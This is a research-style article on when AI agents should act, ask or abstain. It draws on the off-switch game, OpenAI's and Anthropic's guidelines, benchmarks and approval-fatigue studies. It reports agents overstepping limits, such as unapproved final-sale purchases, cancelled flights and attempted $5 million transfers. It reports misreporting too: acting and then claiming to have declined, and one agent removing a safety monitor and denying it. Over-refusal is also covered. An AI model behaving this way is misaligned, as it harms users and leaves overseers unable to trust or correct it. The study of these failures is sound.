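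Softer methods did less to protect users' attention. Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demands on it by only 16%, and Zhang and colleagues' version of Dong and colleagues' method didn't reduce them at all. But the result is weak evidence against the full calculation, because this version compared a question's estimated information gain with a threshold and so could have approved informative questions about things that hardly mattered.

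Failing to learn what shoppers want may be a bigger problem for shopping agents than asking too many questions. Each simulated shopper had about seven requirements that the first request left out, and the agents learned only 31% of them, even with no limit on questions. Real people may volunteer more, refuse to answer or lose patience.

### The off-switch game

Asking permission also gives the user a chance to stop the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to let it continue or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

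If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, the robot never does worse by waiting. Suppose it plans to buy the non-returnable headphones and is 95% sure the person wants them. It can expect $6.50 from acting and $9.50 from waiting. The $3 difference is again the value of information, because the person's decision reveals whether the purchase is a good one. Waiting is better unless the robot is already certain whether its plan is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that AI systems should remain suitably uncertain about people's preferences, since this gives them a reason to accept correction.

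The argument weakens when people make mistakes. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has a clear task and the toddler couldn't tell whether it was driving badly.

The surer a robot is that a purchase is good, the more reliable the person has to be for waiting to help. In the headphones example, suppose the person gives the wrong answer equally often whether the purchase is good or bad. A robot that is 95% sure the purchase is good gains from waiting if the person is wrong less than 24% of the time. If it is 99% sure, the limit falls to 5.7%.

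Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version for a robot whose estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve:

Advantage of waiting = σ² × R − |μ| × C

Here, μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures how uncertain that estimate is. R measures how strongly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's true value, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to wait only if the person's decisions depend on whether the action is good. If the person pressed the switch at random, R would be zero.

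*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain would defer so often that it would be of little use. The original game also leaves out some practical difficulties, since it covers a single decision, waiting has no penalty, and the robot can't learn about the person's preferences except by deferring.

### When the answer is wrong

If users give the wrong answer 5% of the time, both thresholds for the headphones change. The agent should act without asking when the probability that the user wants them is above 98.3%, instead of 99.2%. The threshold for asking rises far more, from 5% to 28%, because a user who mistakenly says yes to an unwanted purchase loses $60. An agent should therefore do nothing when that probability is low, especially if the user tends to approve requests without reading them.

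*CAPTURE* (2026) proves a simple version of this rule for cases where every wrong decision carries a penalty of one unit. The agent should ask only if its own chance of error is greater than the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong.

Whether an agent should ask can depend as much on the penalty assigned to asking as on the agent's accuracy. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot diagnosing why it failed to lift something, and allows for imperfect human answers. With the paper's assumed penalties, the robot should ask if its diagnoses are right 40% of the time and act if they are right 80% of the time. The break-even accuracy is 59%, and doubling the penalty for asking lowers it to 24%.

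A clarifying question can also make people less careful about the recommendation that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday tasks, such as choosing earbuds or arranging to have a smart lock installed. Half of them answered two clarifying questions before they saw the assistant's recommendation. Some recommendations broke one of the task's stated requirements, such as installation within a week.

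People who had answered the assistant's questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking its recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were also more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. For example, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install the lock themselves, follow their preference, and still miss the deadline.

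This adds a cost that the formulas leave out. Suppose one in ten of an agent's shopping carts contains a $60 mistake that its question doesn't prevent. If the question makes users ten percentage points more likely to approve such a cart, it adds 0.1 × 0.1 × $60, or $0.60, to the expected loss. The total cost of the question would then be $1.10 instead of $0.50.

### When confidence is too high

The thresholds work only if the agent's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the agent is right about 95% of the time when it is 95% confident. An agent that is 99.5% confident but right only 95% of the time will buy the headphones without asking, which costs an average of $2.50 more than asking would.

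In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1 was overconfident on every benchmark, and the average gap between its confidence and its success rate ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points. When confidence is that inaccurate, raising the threshold from 90% to 99.2% means very little.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents that learned to predict whether they would complete simulated household tasks. Training that scored their confidence against the final result reduced the average gap between the two from 42 percentage points to less than 12. That could be accurate enough for deciding when to hand a task to a person, but not for buying non-returnable headphones, where the agent can be wrong at most 0.8% of the time.

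A company could rely on the agent's record instead of its stated confidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.83%, the company would need to see about 360 similar purchases in a row without a mistake. An agent might build such a record with milk, but probably not with headphones.

Agents may also fail to weigh the drawbacks of asking. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven freely downloadable models on multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert for a points penalty. A correct answer earned one point. At the highest penalty, a model scored lower with a correct answer from the expert than with a wrong answer of its own. The models still consulted the expert between 21% and 94% of the time.

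In a related test, simple software outside the model compared the expected scores and chose between the model's answer and the expert's. This earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. The software did just as well when it used each model's overall accuracy instead of the model's confidence in each answer. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing the expected scores correctly.

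Models can also ask too little. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models could recognise ambiguous questions but typically answered more than 95% of all questions directly.

### Small errors that repeat or spread

The formulas treat each purchase as a separate decision, which can understate the cost of a repeated mistake. Suppose an agent buys a brand of milk that costs $0.40 extra each week, and there is a 20% chance that the user would rather save the money. The expected loss is $0.08 a week, so a question that costs $0.50 never seems worthwhile. But over a year the expected loss is $4.16, and a single question could prevent nearly all of it. The agent should compare the cost of asking with the total expected loss on all the purchases that the answer would affect.

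An early mistake can also spread to later decisions. An agent that misreads "next weekend" may first write the wrong date in a travel plan, where it is easy to correct. It then books a train, hotel, restaurant and concert for that date. Each booking looks safe because it matches the plan. If a wrong date would cost the user $60 per booking, the agent should treat the date as a $240 decision from the start and ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure.

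### Costs to other people

Horvitz's calculation includes only the user's gains and losses. When the user can return the headphones for $5, the shop may still have to inspect, repack and resell them. If that costs the shop $15, the total loss is $20 and the upper threshold rises from 90% to 97.5%. An agent that considered only its user would buy without asking when the probability was between 90% and 97.5%, even though the expected loss to the user and the shop together would be greater than the value of skipping the question.

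Asking the user before acting doesn't protect other people affected by the action. Someone who can't decide where to eat may happily let an agent book tables at three restaurants and cancel two at the last minute. The user has given an informed answer, but two restaurants are left with empty tables. To protect them, the agent would need a rule against such bookings, or the restaurants would need to charge for late cancellations.

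### Preferences that don't exist yet

Users may not be able to answer a question about something they have never thought about. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. For each of ten features, such as price, neckline and material, participants could state a preference or ask for help. No participant could state a preference for all ten without help.

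Some people needed to see examples, and others needed an explanation, perhaps of how two fabrics differ. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference, so the figures don't show whether people would have had the same preference the next day or been happy with the sweater.

Saracay and colleagues tested five language models with simulated shoppers who could state some preferences only after a suitable example or explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led the shopper to the right product 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to help the shopper form them. No model exceeded 56% in any of the three product categories. The models asked many questions and showed examples, but didn't explain technical features.

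For such users, the agent has to use the formulas to compare different kinds of help. Showing someone three pairs of headphones might take $1.50 worth of their time instead of $0.50, but produce a meaningful answer. The thresholds for the $60 pair would then be 15% and 97.5%. If returns are easy, the agent could instead send one pair for the user to try, much as Sheil recommended building software so that clients could react to it. Before booking a non-refundable holiday, the agent would have to provide the examples and explanations.

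## What AI assistants are told to do and what they do

AI companies describe in words, not formulas, when their assistants should act and when they should ask. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026, and Anthropic a document it calls Claude's constitution. Both companies want an assistant to work out what a vague request means without assuming too much. In recent tests, though, models from several companies often went ahead when they should have stopped or asked.

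### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's updated Model Spec puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes the aim as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

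A model that acts on predicted intent has to guess what the user wants, and OpenAI limits what it may do with the guess. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is little help in cases the user didn't foresee, while one that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the user may later regret sending. The model can point this out, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". By the same reasoning, an agent that correctly predicts a customer would approve a purchase still doesn't have the customer's approval.

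If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to satisfy every likely meaning, as the shopping agent did with "under $150". It should check with users when they might not endorse their request on reflection. When necessary, it should ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative.

OpenAI also added a subsection called "consider context carefully". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says it covers past conversations and memories. The model should use these to understand what a person wants, but not to override the details of the current request. If a customer who always buys whole milk asks for skimmed, the agent should order skimmed.

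Side effects are results of an action that the user didn't request. In the version from a year earlier, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It told its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

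In October, OpenAI made its rule on controlling and reporting side effects a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference, because users could already permit many side effects. OpenAI also told its models to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

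### Anthropic's constitution and a messy desktop

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, pay attention to the person's underlying goals and unstated standards, and stay within the scope of what people have asked and authorised it to do.

Anthropic recognises that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task. It suggests that Claude find a way to ask while it continues working, or make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. But it considers a pause for confirmation most likely to be worth the delay just before a potentially destructive action. This agrees with the threshold rule, under which an agent needs to be surer of its guess as the loss from a mistake grows.

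Suppose a user tells each company's assistant to "clean up my desktop". Only straightening the icons would be too literal a reading of the request, and deleting old files would be too liberal. Under either company's rules, a sensible assistant could move the files into labelled folders, tell the user where they went and ask before deleting anything. It wouldn't need to ask how to arrange the folders, because the user could easily move the files back.

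OpenAI's and Anthropic's guidelines differ mainly in style. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue. If the user added "delete whatever you like, and don't ask", that explicit instruction would override OpenAI's default on side effects, while Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement about what the user meant. If the desktop held the only copies of the user's wedding photos, both assistants should probably still mention them.

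Neither company's rules give a number for how sure an assistant should be before it acts, so two models could follow the same rules and check with the user at very different levels of confidence. Models may also fail to follow the rules, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. Constantin reports that the week before the update, OpenAI disclosed a case in which an agent removed a safety monitor and falsely denied it.

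### Measuring permission separately from taste

*Preference Is Not Permission*, published in October 2026, tested how far models would go in making a purchase. Shimizu and colleagues made short profiles from the histories of real Amazon reviewers who had repeatedly complained about one thing, such as how clothes fit. They paired each profile with a request, such as "a hoodie in size M", and a product the agent could buy.

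In the basic version of each scenario, everything favoured buying. The product suited the shopper's taste, the product information addressed their usual complaint, and the price was well under their limit. They could return it within 30 days for about $8 in postage, and it was in stock. The researchers then changed one detail at a time and left the product and the request alone, so that any change in a model's behaviour came from that detail. They varied four factors that have nothing to do with taste:

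- *Evidence*: the product information addressed the shopper's complaint, was contradictory or didn't mention it.
- *Reversibility*: the shop accepted returns or the sale was final.
- *Price*: the product cost between 12% and 90% of the shopper's limit. A later version went 20% over it.
- *Urgency*: the product was in stock or likely to sell out.

They built similar hotel scenarios from complaints in Booking.com reviews, such as noise and uncomfortable beds, with free cancellation in place of returns. Other versions combined two problems, such as a final sale with no evidence, or offered a discount that ended within hours.

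Fifteen people then read the scenarios as if they were the shopper and chose the furthest an agent could go without asking. The options were "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". One person judged all 270 scenarios and the other fourteen judged 60 each, which gave 1,110 answers.

The study centers on the distinction between how well an item suits a person and how far an agent may go in buying it. A recommender can score the fit from 0 to 1. Permission has three levels, and it can change while the score stays the same. If a shop stops accepting returns, for example, a hoodie still suits the buyer just as well, but the buyer may now want the agent to ask before ordering it.

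Annotators often withheld permission to buy even when nothing was wrong. Of the 63 answers to the basic scenarios, 26 allowed an automatic purchase, 33 required the agent to confirm first and 4 ruled out buying. An agent that knew the shopper's taste perfectly and bought every good match would have gone too far according to 59% of these answers. Annotators allowed automatic purchases more often for hotels (50%) than for clothes (25%).

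### How often sixteen models overstepped

The researchers tested sixteen models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba, but none from Anthropic, on the same scenarios. They told each model that the shopper had delegated the purchase, wanted it completed and didn't want to hear from the agent unless truly necessary. In a second run, they added a short list of rules based on one annotator's answers, such as asking before buying an item that couldn't be returned.

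The table shows how often each model bought something when the annotator had not allowed an automatic purchase. This is *overreach*, when an agent does more without asking than its user would have allowed.

| Model | Without the person's rules | With the person's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 17% |
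| GPT-5 | 51% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 61% | 19% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73% | 35% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74% | 20% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 87% | 48% |

The average was 62% without the rules and 27% with them. But the rules also increased the share of permitted purchases that models failed to make, from 15% to 36%. The researchers wrote each person's rules from the same answers they used for scoring, so the second column shows how well models follow accurate rules, not how well the rules would work for new purchases.

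Shimizu and colleagues counted a model as buying an item once it added the item to the cart, and 97% of these cases reached checkout or payment. The main exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which often stopped at the cart when evidence was weak, so it behaved somewhat better than its figure suggests.

### Final sales and missing evidence

A separate test varied the shopper's instruction. The most cautious version told the agent to ask whenever it had any doubt. The most permissive told it to buy the best match and added, "don't bother checking with me". The next table shows how often the models held back from buying under each instruction.

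| Problem with the purchase | Cautious instruction | Permissive instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing or contradictory, clothes | 100% | 60% |
| Evidence missing or contradictory, hotels | 98% | 59% |
| Final sale, clothes | 92% | 17% |
| No refund, hotels | 81% | 10% |
| Evidence missing and stock running low | 100% | 58% |

The models and people differed most on final sales. The annotators agreed about these more than about any other problem, and nearly all wanted the agent to confirm first. Under the permissive instruction, the models mostly bought the item anyway. This matters because an agent should be much surer of its guess when the buyer can't return the item, as the earlier headphones example showed.

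The models differed much more when the evidence was weak. Under the permissive instruction, the Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 still held back nearly every time, while several of the smaller models almost never did. A warning that stock was running low raised the rate of purchases made without evidence by 12 percentage points on average.

The models treated the shopper's limit as a firm rule but didn't become more careful as the price approached it. Under the three most permissive of five instructions, they bought between 91% and 99% of the time whether the item cost 12% or 90% of the limit (for example, $18 or $135 with a $150 limit). At 20% over the limit, they bought 0.4% of the time.

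A very low price could also be a warning sign. When an unrated seller offered a large, unexplained discount, the more careful models refused to buy and the others went ahead. The annotators disagreed about this offer. They asked for confirmation in 23 of their 62 answers, which the models almost never did.

When the scenario described a product as a poor match for the shopper's taste, models still bought it 89% of the time, though only 29% of the annotators' answers allowed the purchase.

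Some models appeared to detect that the evidence was weak and buy anyway. Each model had to rate the evidence as well as make a decision. In 60% of purchases made on weak evidence, the model rated the evidence as missing or contradictory. However, the requested format put the decision before the rating, so some models may have produced the rating too late for it to affect the decision.

The researchers scored both overstepping and excessive caution by counting the levels between the model's choice and the annotator's. Buying when a person wanted to be asked first was one level too far, and buying when they had ruled it out was two. Under the permissive instruction, the four models that overstepped most, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, went more than 0.85 levels too far on average. The Gemini models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 overstepped least but were also the most likely to refuse purchases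 that people would have allowed.

### How much of this is overreach?

The instructions pushed the models towards buying. Each annotator judged a scenario once rather than separately for each instruction, so the comparison doesn't account for a shopper who said "don't bother checking with me". That shopper gave the agent more freedom, so some of the purchases counted as overreach may have followed the shopper's instructions.

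The instruction can't explain all of the overreach. On the study's measure of overreach with weak evidence, the models scored 0 under the two cautious instructions, 0.22 when the shopper neutrally asked them to complete the purchase, and 0.36 under the most permissive wording. The neutral request didn't tell the models not to ask questions, yet its score was more than half that of the most permissive wording. The ranking of the models also changed little when the researchers reworded the instruction in 24 ways.

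The annotators were also playing assigned shoppers, and none of them risked any money. They came from the researchers' own network, and two were or later became co-authors. They often disagreed, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main conclusions stayed the same when the researchers left out both co-authors. Still, the exact percentages are a poor guide to how often a real shopping agent oversteps. The differences between models and between factors are more reliable, because the researchers tested every model on the same scenarios.

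### A second opinion and a personal boundary

The researchers tried two ways to reduce overreach. In the first, a separate, cheaper model checked each purchase before it went through. This model received the shopper's usual complaint and the product information, but not the instruction to buy. If the product information didn't address the complaint, the agent had to ask the shopper.

This check stopped every purchase based on weak evidence. Under the most permissive instruction, it required 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agent had asked about every purchase. But the researchers wrote the scenarios so that evidence was plainly present or missing, and real product pages are less clear. The check also didn't cover whether items could be returned, so it wouldn't have prevented the final-sale purchases.

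The second method fitted a simple statistical model to some of each annotator's answers and used it to predict whether that person would allow an automatic purchase in other scenarios. After 30 to 40 answers, its predictions were right 79% of the time for the median annotator, with a range from 61% to 93%.

The 79% should be compared with a baseline, because most people usually said no. In a related comparison, always predicting a person's most common answer was right 68% of the time on average. The best single combination of AI model and instruction for everyone was right 72% of the time, and the personal model, which learned from each person's own answers, was right 82% of the time.

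The personal model wasn't accurate enough to replace asking. When it predicted that someone would allow an automatic purchase, it was right only about 63% of the time, so an agent that relied on it would overstep in more than a third of the purchases it made without asking. The model could be more useful for deciding which purchases to ask about first.

Teaching an agent this way also takes time. If each answer takes $0.50 worth of the shopper's time, as in the earlier examples, 40 answers take $20 worth. The shopper may also have to start again for each kind of purchase. A model trained on one annotator's answers about clothes or hotels was right 83–91% of the time within the same category, but only 31–32% in the other, which is no better than guessing among the three possible answers. The researchers could run this test only on the one annotator who had judged all 270 scenarios, a member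 of their own team, so other people's boundaries might carry over better.

### AgentAbstain

Well before shopping agents became common, researchers were testing whether language models recognise missing information. Noisy-ToolBench removed details from requests and found that models often invented them instead of asking. ToolBeHonest tested whether models could recognise tasks they had no means of completing, and leading models scored 37–45%. AbstentionBench, from 2025, used about 35,000 questions without a proper answer. These tests mostly examined a single response or the decision before a task began, so they couldn't show how an agent handles a problem it discovers halfway through.

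In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that use software tools on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single detail, and the agent should complete one and hold back in the other. In one pair, the agent has to write a briefing from the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law. In the version where it should hold back, the file is labelled 2024, but the official register lists 2025 as the approved version.

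To pass the second version, the agent had to avoid the critical action and either refuse or ask a question. An agent that always acted would pass every first version, and one that always refused would pass every second version, but neither would pass a complete pair. An agent choosing at random would pass at most 25% of pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models released up to spring 2026:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Passed both |
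|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

On average, agents failed 19% of the tasks they should have completed and 41% of those where they should have held back. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back than at acting.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 passed almost the same share of pairs, but they would suit different work. If 5 of every 100 real requests contained a hidden problem, then at the rates in the table, Opus would fail about 13 more of the ordinary requests than Gemini and prevent about 0.7 more mistakes on the problem requests. Opus would be the better choice only if such a mistake were about 20 times as bad as failing an ordinary request. That could be true of bank transfers but probably not of grocery orders.

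The type of problem mattered more than when the agent could have noticed it. Agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed, passing 67% of those pairs, and worst when two sources contradicted each other, passing 28%. They were no more careful with tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than with tasks that only called for a report. This resembles the result for final sales, where the models took little account of whether they could undo the purchase.

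Some failures did no damage. In 18% of attempts at tasks where the agent should have held back, it stopped without explaining why. In another 20%, it went ahead without objecting. In the remaining failures, 2.6% of attempts, it took the action and then told the user that it had declined or needed clarification. Liu and colleagues consider this the most dangerous failure, because a user who believes nothing has happened won't try to undo the action.

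Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. The traveller would have lost the old seat without getting a new one. Three models tried to send $5 million by bank transfer and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money.

Software generated the tasks, and a language model judged the agents' final messages. Three people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and each rated at least 94% of them as well designed. Each agent attempted each task only once. Newer models may do better, since GPT-6 Astra asked questions far more efficiently than GPT-4.1 in the study of limited questions. But that study didn't test whether agents stop when they discover a problem.

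### Why training might favour guessing

One explanation is that training rewards finished tasks. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task correctly and nothing for a wrong result or for stopping to ask. If it is 40% sure what the user wants, guessing earns 0.4 points on average and asking earns none. Guessing would still score higher than asking if the agent were only 1% sure.

If a right result earns 1 point and a wrong one loses *k* points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above k ÷ (1 + k). With a penalty of 1 point, the agent should be more than 50% sure. With a penalty of 6 points, the same ratio of loss to benefit as for the non-returnable headphones, it should be more than about 86% sure. Training could also include a simulated user who answers questions. The agent could then ask, get the answer and finish the task, so asking would be worthwhile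 even without a penalty for mistakes.

The arithmetic shows that a scoring system could teach an agent to guess, but companies publish too little about how they score such tasks in training to tell whether today's models learned to guess this way. Liu and colleagues write that agents need separate training in restraint, but they didn't train any models to test this. They also cite an argument by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that tests which count only completed tasks bias agents towards compliance.

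There is better evidence that training *can* change how models behave. Deng and colleagues rewarded a small model for asking useful questions, and it helped other agents more than a larger model without that training did. Training can also make models too cautious. Liu and colleagues cite earlier benchmarks in which safety training made models refuse harmless requests.

Differences between companies suggest that greater ability doesn't inevitably lead to guessing. In AgentAbstain, newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at holding back. Models that anyone can download completed about as many tasks as the companies' private ones, 81% against 80%, but held back correctly less often, 53% against 62%. How developers build their models probably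 explains these differences, but they change many things at once, so the comparison can't identify which change is responsible.

Many agents seem to detect a problem and not act on it, though some failures may happen because the agent doesn't notice the problem. In AgentAbstain's tasks where the problem emerged partway through, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already shown it to the agent. The models that bought clothes despite rating the evidence as weak also fit this pattern. If so, a company would gain more by training agents to respond to warning signs than by making them better at finding them.

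Another possible explanation is that people who rate answers during training prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question. That is plausible if they rate one reply at a time and never see what happens next. But Zheng and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with an assistant after answering its clarifying questions, so raters may not dislike questions as much as this explanation requires.

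A company that earns money from completed purchases might also prefer an agent that buys without asking. OpenAI has publicly committed to optimising its models' responses for users' benefit, not revenue. None of these studies tested whether commercial motives affect how often an agent asks.

A developer could test the main explanation by training two copies of the same model on the same tasks. One copy would get no points for asking a question, and the other would have a simulated user who answers. If the first copy guessed much more often on new tasks, the scoring would be the likely cause.

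## Making confirmations work

A confirmation protects a user only if they notice when something is wrong and say no. *Approval fatigue* is the habit of approving prompts without reading them after seeing too many. The best evidence on it comes from programming agents, which can show dozens of permission prompts a day.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, long asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

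These figures don't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of commands if 97% are harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

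The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout a session. Fatigue is the likely cause, unless hasty testers got through more prompts.

Anthropic published the test to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that blocked 89% of the same commands. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorised.

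OpenAI has made a similar change to its programming agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that frequent prompts led some users to turn off the restrictions and others to write rules that allowed far too much. In a typical 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted the user. The automatic reviewer rejected 7 of those, and only 3 ended in a question to the user.

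Users may not know when software is approving actions for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval".

### Prompts that don't show the effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of programming agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Of the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss.

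Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Some reports involved both problems. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains. People tend to report disasters, so the study can't show how often agents damage files or how many accidents confirmation prompts prevented.

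According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier step shows the problem.

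Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The action, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
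| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The difference between the last two prompts could be due to chance.

A shopping agent could apply this by replacing "Buy wireless earbuds, $149?" with "Buy earbuds that let in outside sound? You asked for headphones for a flight." But a longer prompt takes more time to read, and people may refuse more purchases they want. Suppose the rates for the shortest and the best prompt applied to the earlier $60 headphones, and reading them took time worth $0.50 and $1. The best prompt would then be worthwhile if the chance of a mistake was above about 6%. The shortest prompt would be enough for the household's usual milk.

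### How careless approval changes the threshold

The basic rule for when to ask assumed that the user's answer was reliable. Suppose instead that the user approves every purchase they want, but also a share *q* of the purchases they don't want. Asking now prevents only the remaining share of the loss, 1 − q. Acting is better than asking when:

(1 − p) × (1 − q) × L < c

Here, p is the chance that the agent's guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong purchase, and c is the cost of asking. If the user misses half the mistakes, the threshold for p falls from 99.2% to 98.3% for the $60 headphones and a $0.50 question.

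The threshold is lower because asking prevents fewer mistakes, not because acting has become safer. An agent that is 98.5% sure has an expected loss of $0.90 if it buys without asking, however careful the user is. Asking a careful user costs $0.50. Asking a user who misses half the mistakes costs $0.50 plus $0.45 for the mistakes that get through, or $0.95 in total, so acting is now 5 cents cheaper than asking.

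Careless approval also raises the lower threshold. The table again assumes that a right purchase is worth $10 to the user.

| Bad purchases the user approves | Do nothing below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 99.2% |
| 50% | 76.3% | 98.3% |
| 86.4% | 84.6% | 93.9% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The last two rows use the rates at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands, overall and after 50 prompts. At 95%, asking is never the best choice. An agent that is 80% sure should ask a user who misses half the mistakes, but should drop the purchase if the user misses 86.4%.

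A company could misuse this formula by making its prompts harder to read. Users would then miss more mistakes, and the company could use the formula to justify skipping more prompts. A high q is a reason to improve the prompts, or to make mistakes less harmful, before giving the agent more freedom.

Each unnecessary prompt also makes later ones less useful. At the testers' rates, a prompt about an unwanted $60 purchase would save the user $10.20 on average early in a session but only $3 after 50 prompts.

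### Alternatives to asking every time

Several other methods can replace some prompts or limit the damage when a prompt fails.

| Method | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A wrong goal or date that would affect every later step | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Spending limits | Large losses | The wrong item at an allowed price |
| Standing rules in plain language | Repeated questions about similar purchases | Cases the user didn't foresee |
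| A delay before the order is final | Mistakes the user spots in time | Mistakes nobody sees until later |
| Easy reversal | Lasting losses from mistakes the user notices | Effects that nobody can undo |
| An itemised report afterwards | Repeats of the same mistake | The first mistake, unless the user can still undo it |

People seem to engage more with plans than with single commands. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changing more often.

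A long task can also include checkpoints. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 39 of 48 participants preferred confirming steps along the way over confirming everything at the end. Checkpoints saved the most time when the agent made a mistake early. An agent booking a holiday, for example, could ask the user to confirm the dates before it books anything.

Telling an agent to stay within a spending limit isn't enough. In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent ignored the user's explicit instructions. In 28, the instructions had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session. The limit should cover total spending over a period as well as each purchase, because a $60 limit per order wouldn't stop an agent from placing ten wrong orders.

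A delay treats silence as agreement, so ten minutes' notice at three in the morning is hardly better than none.

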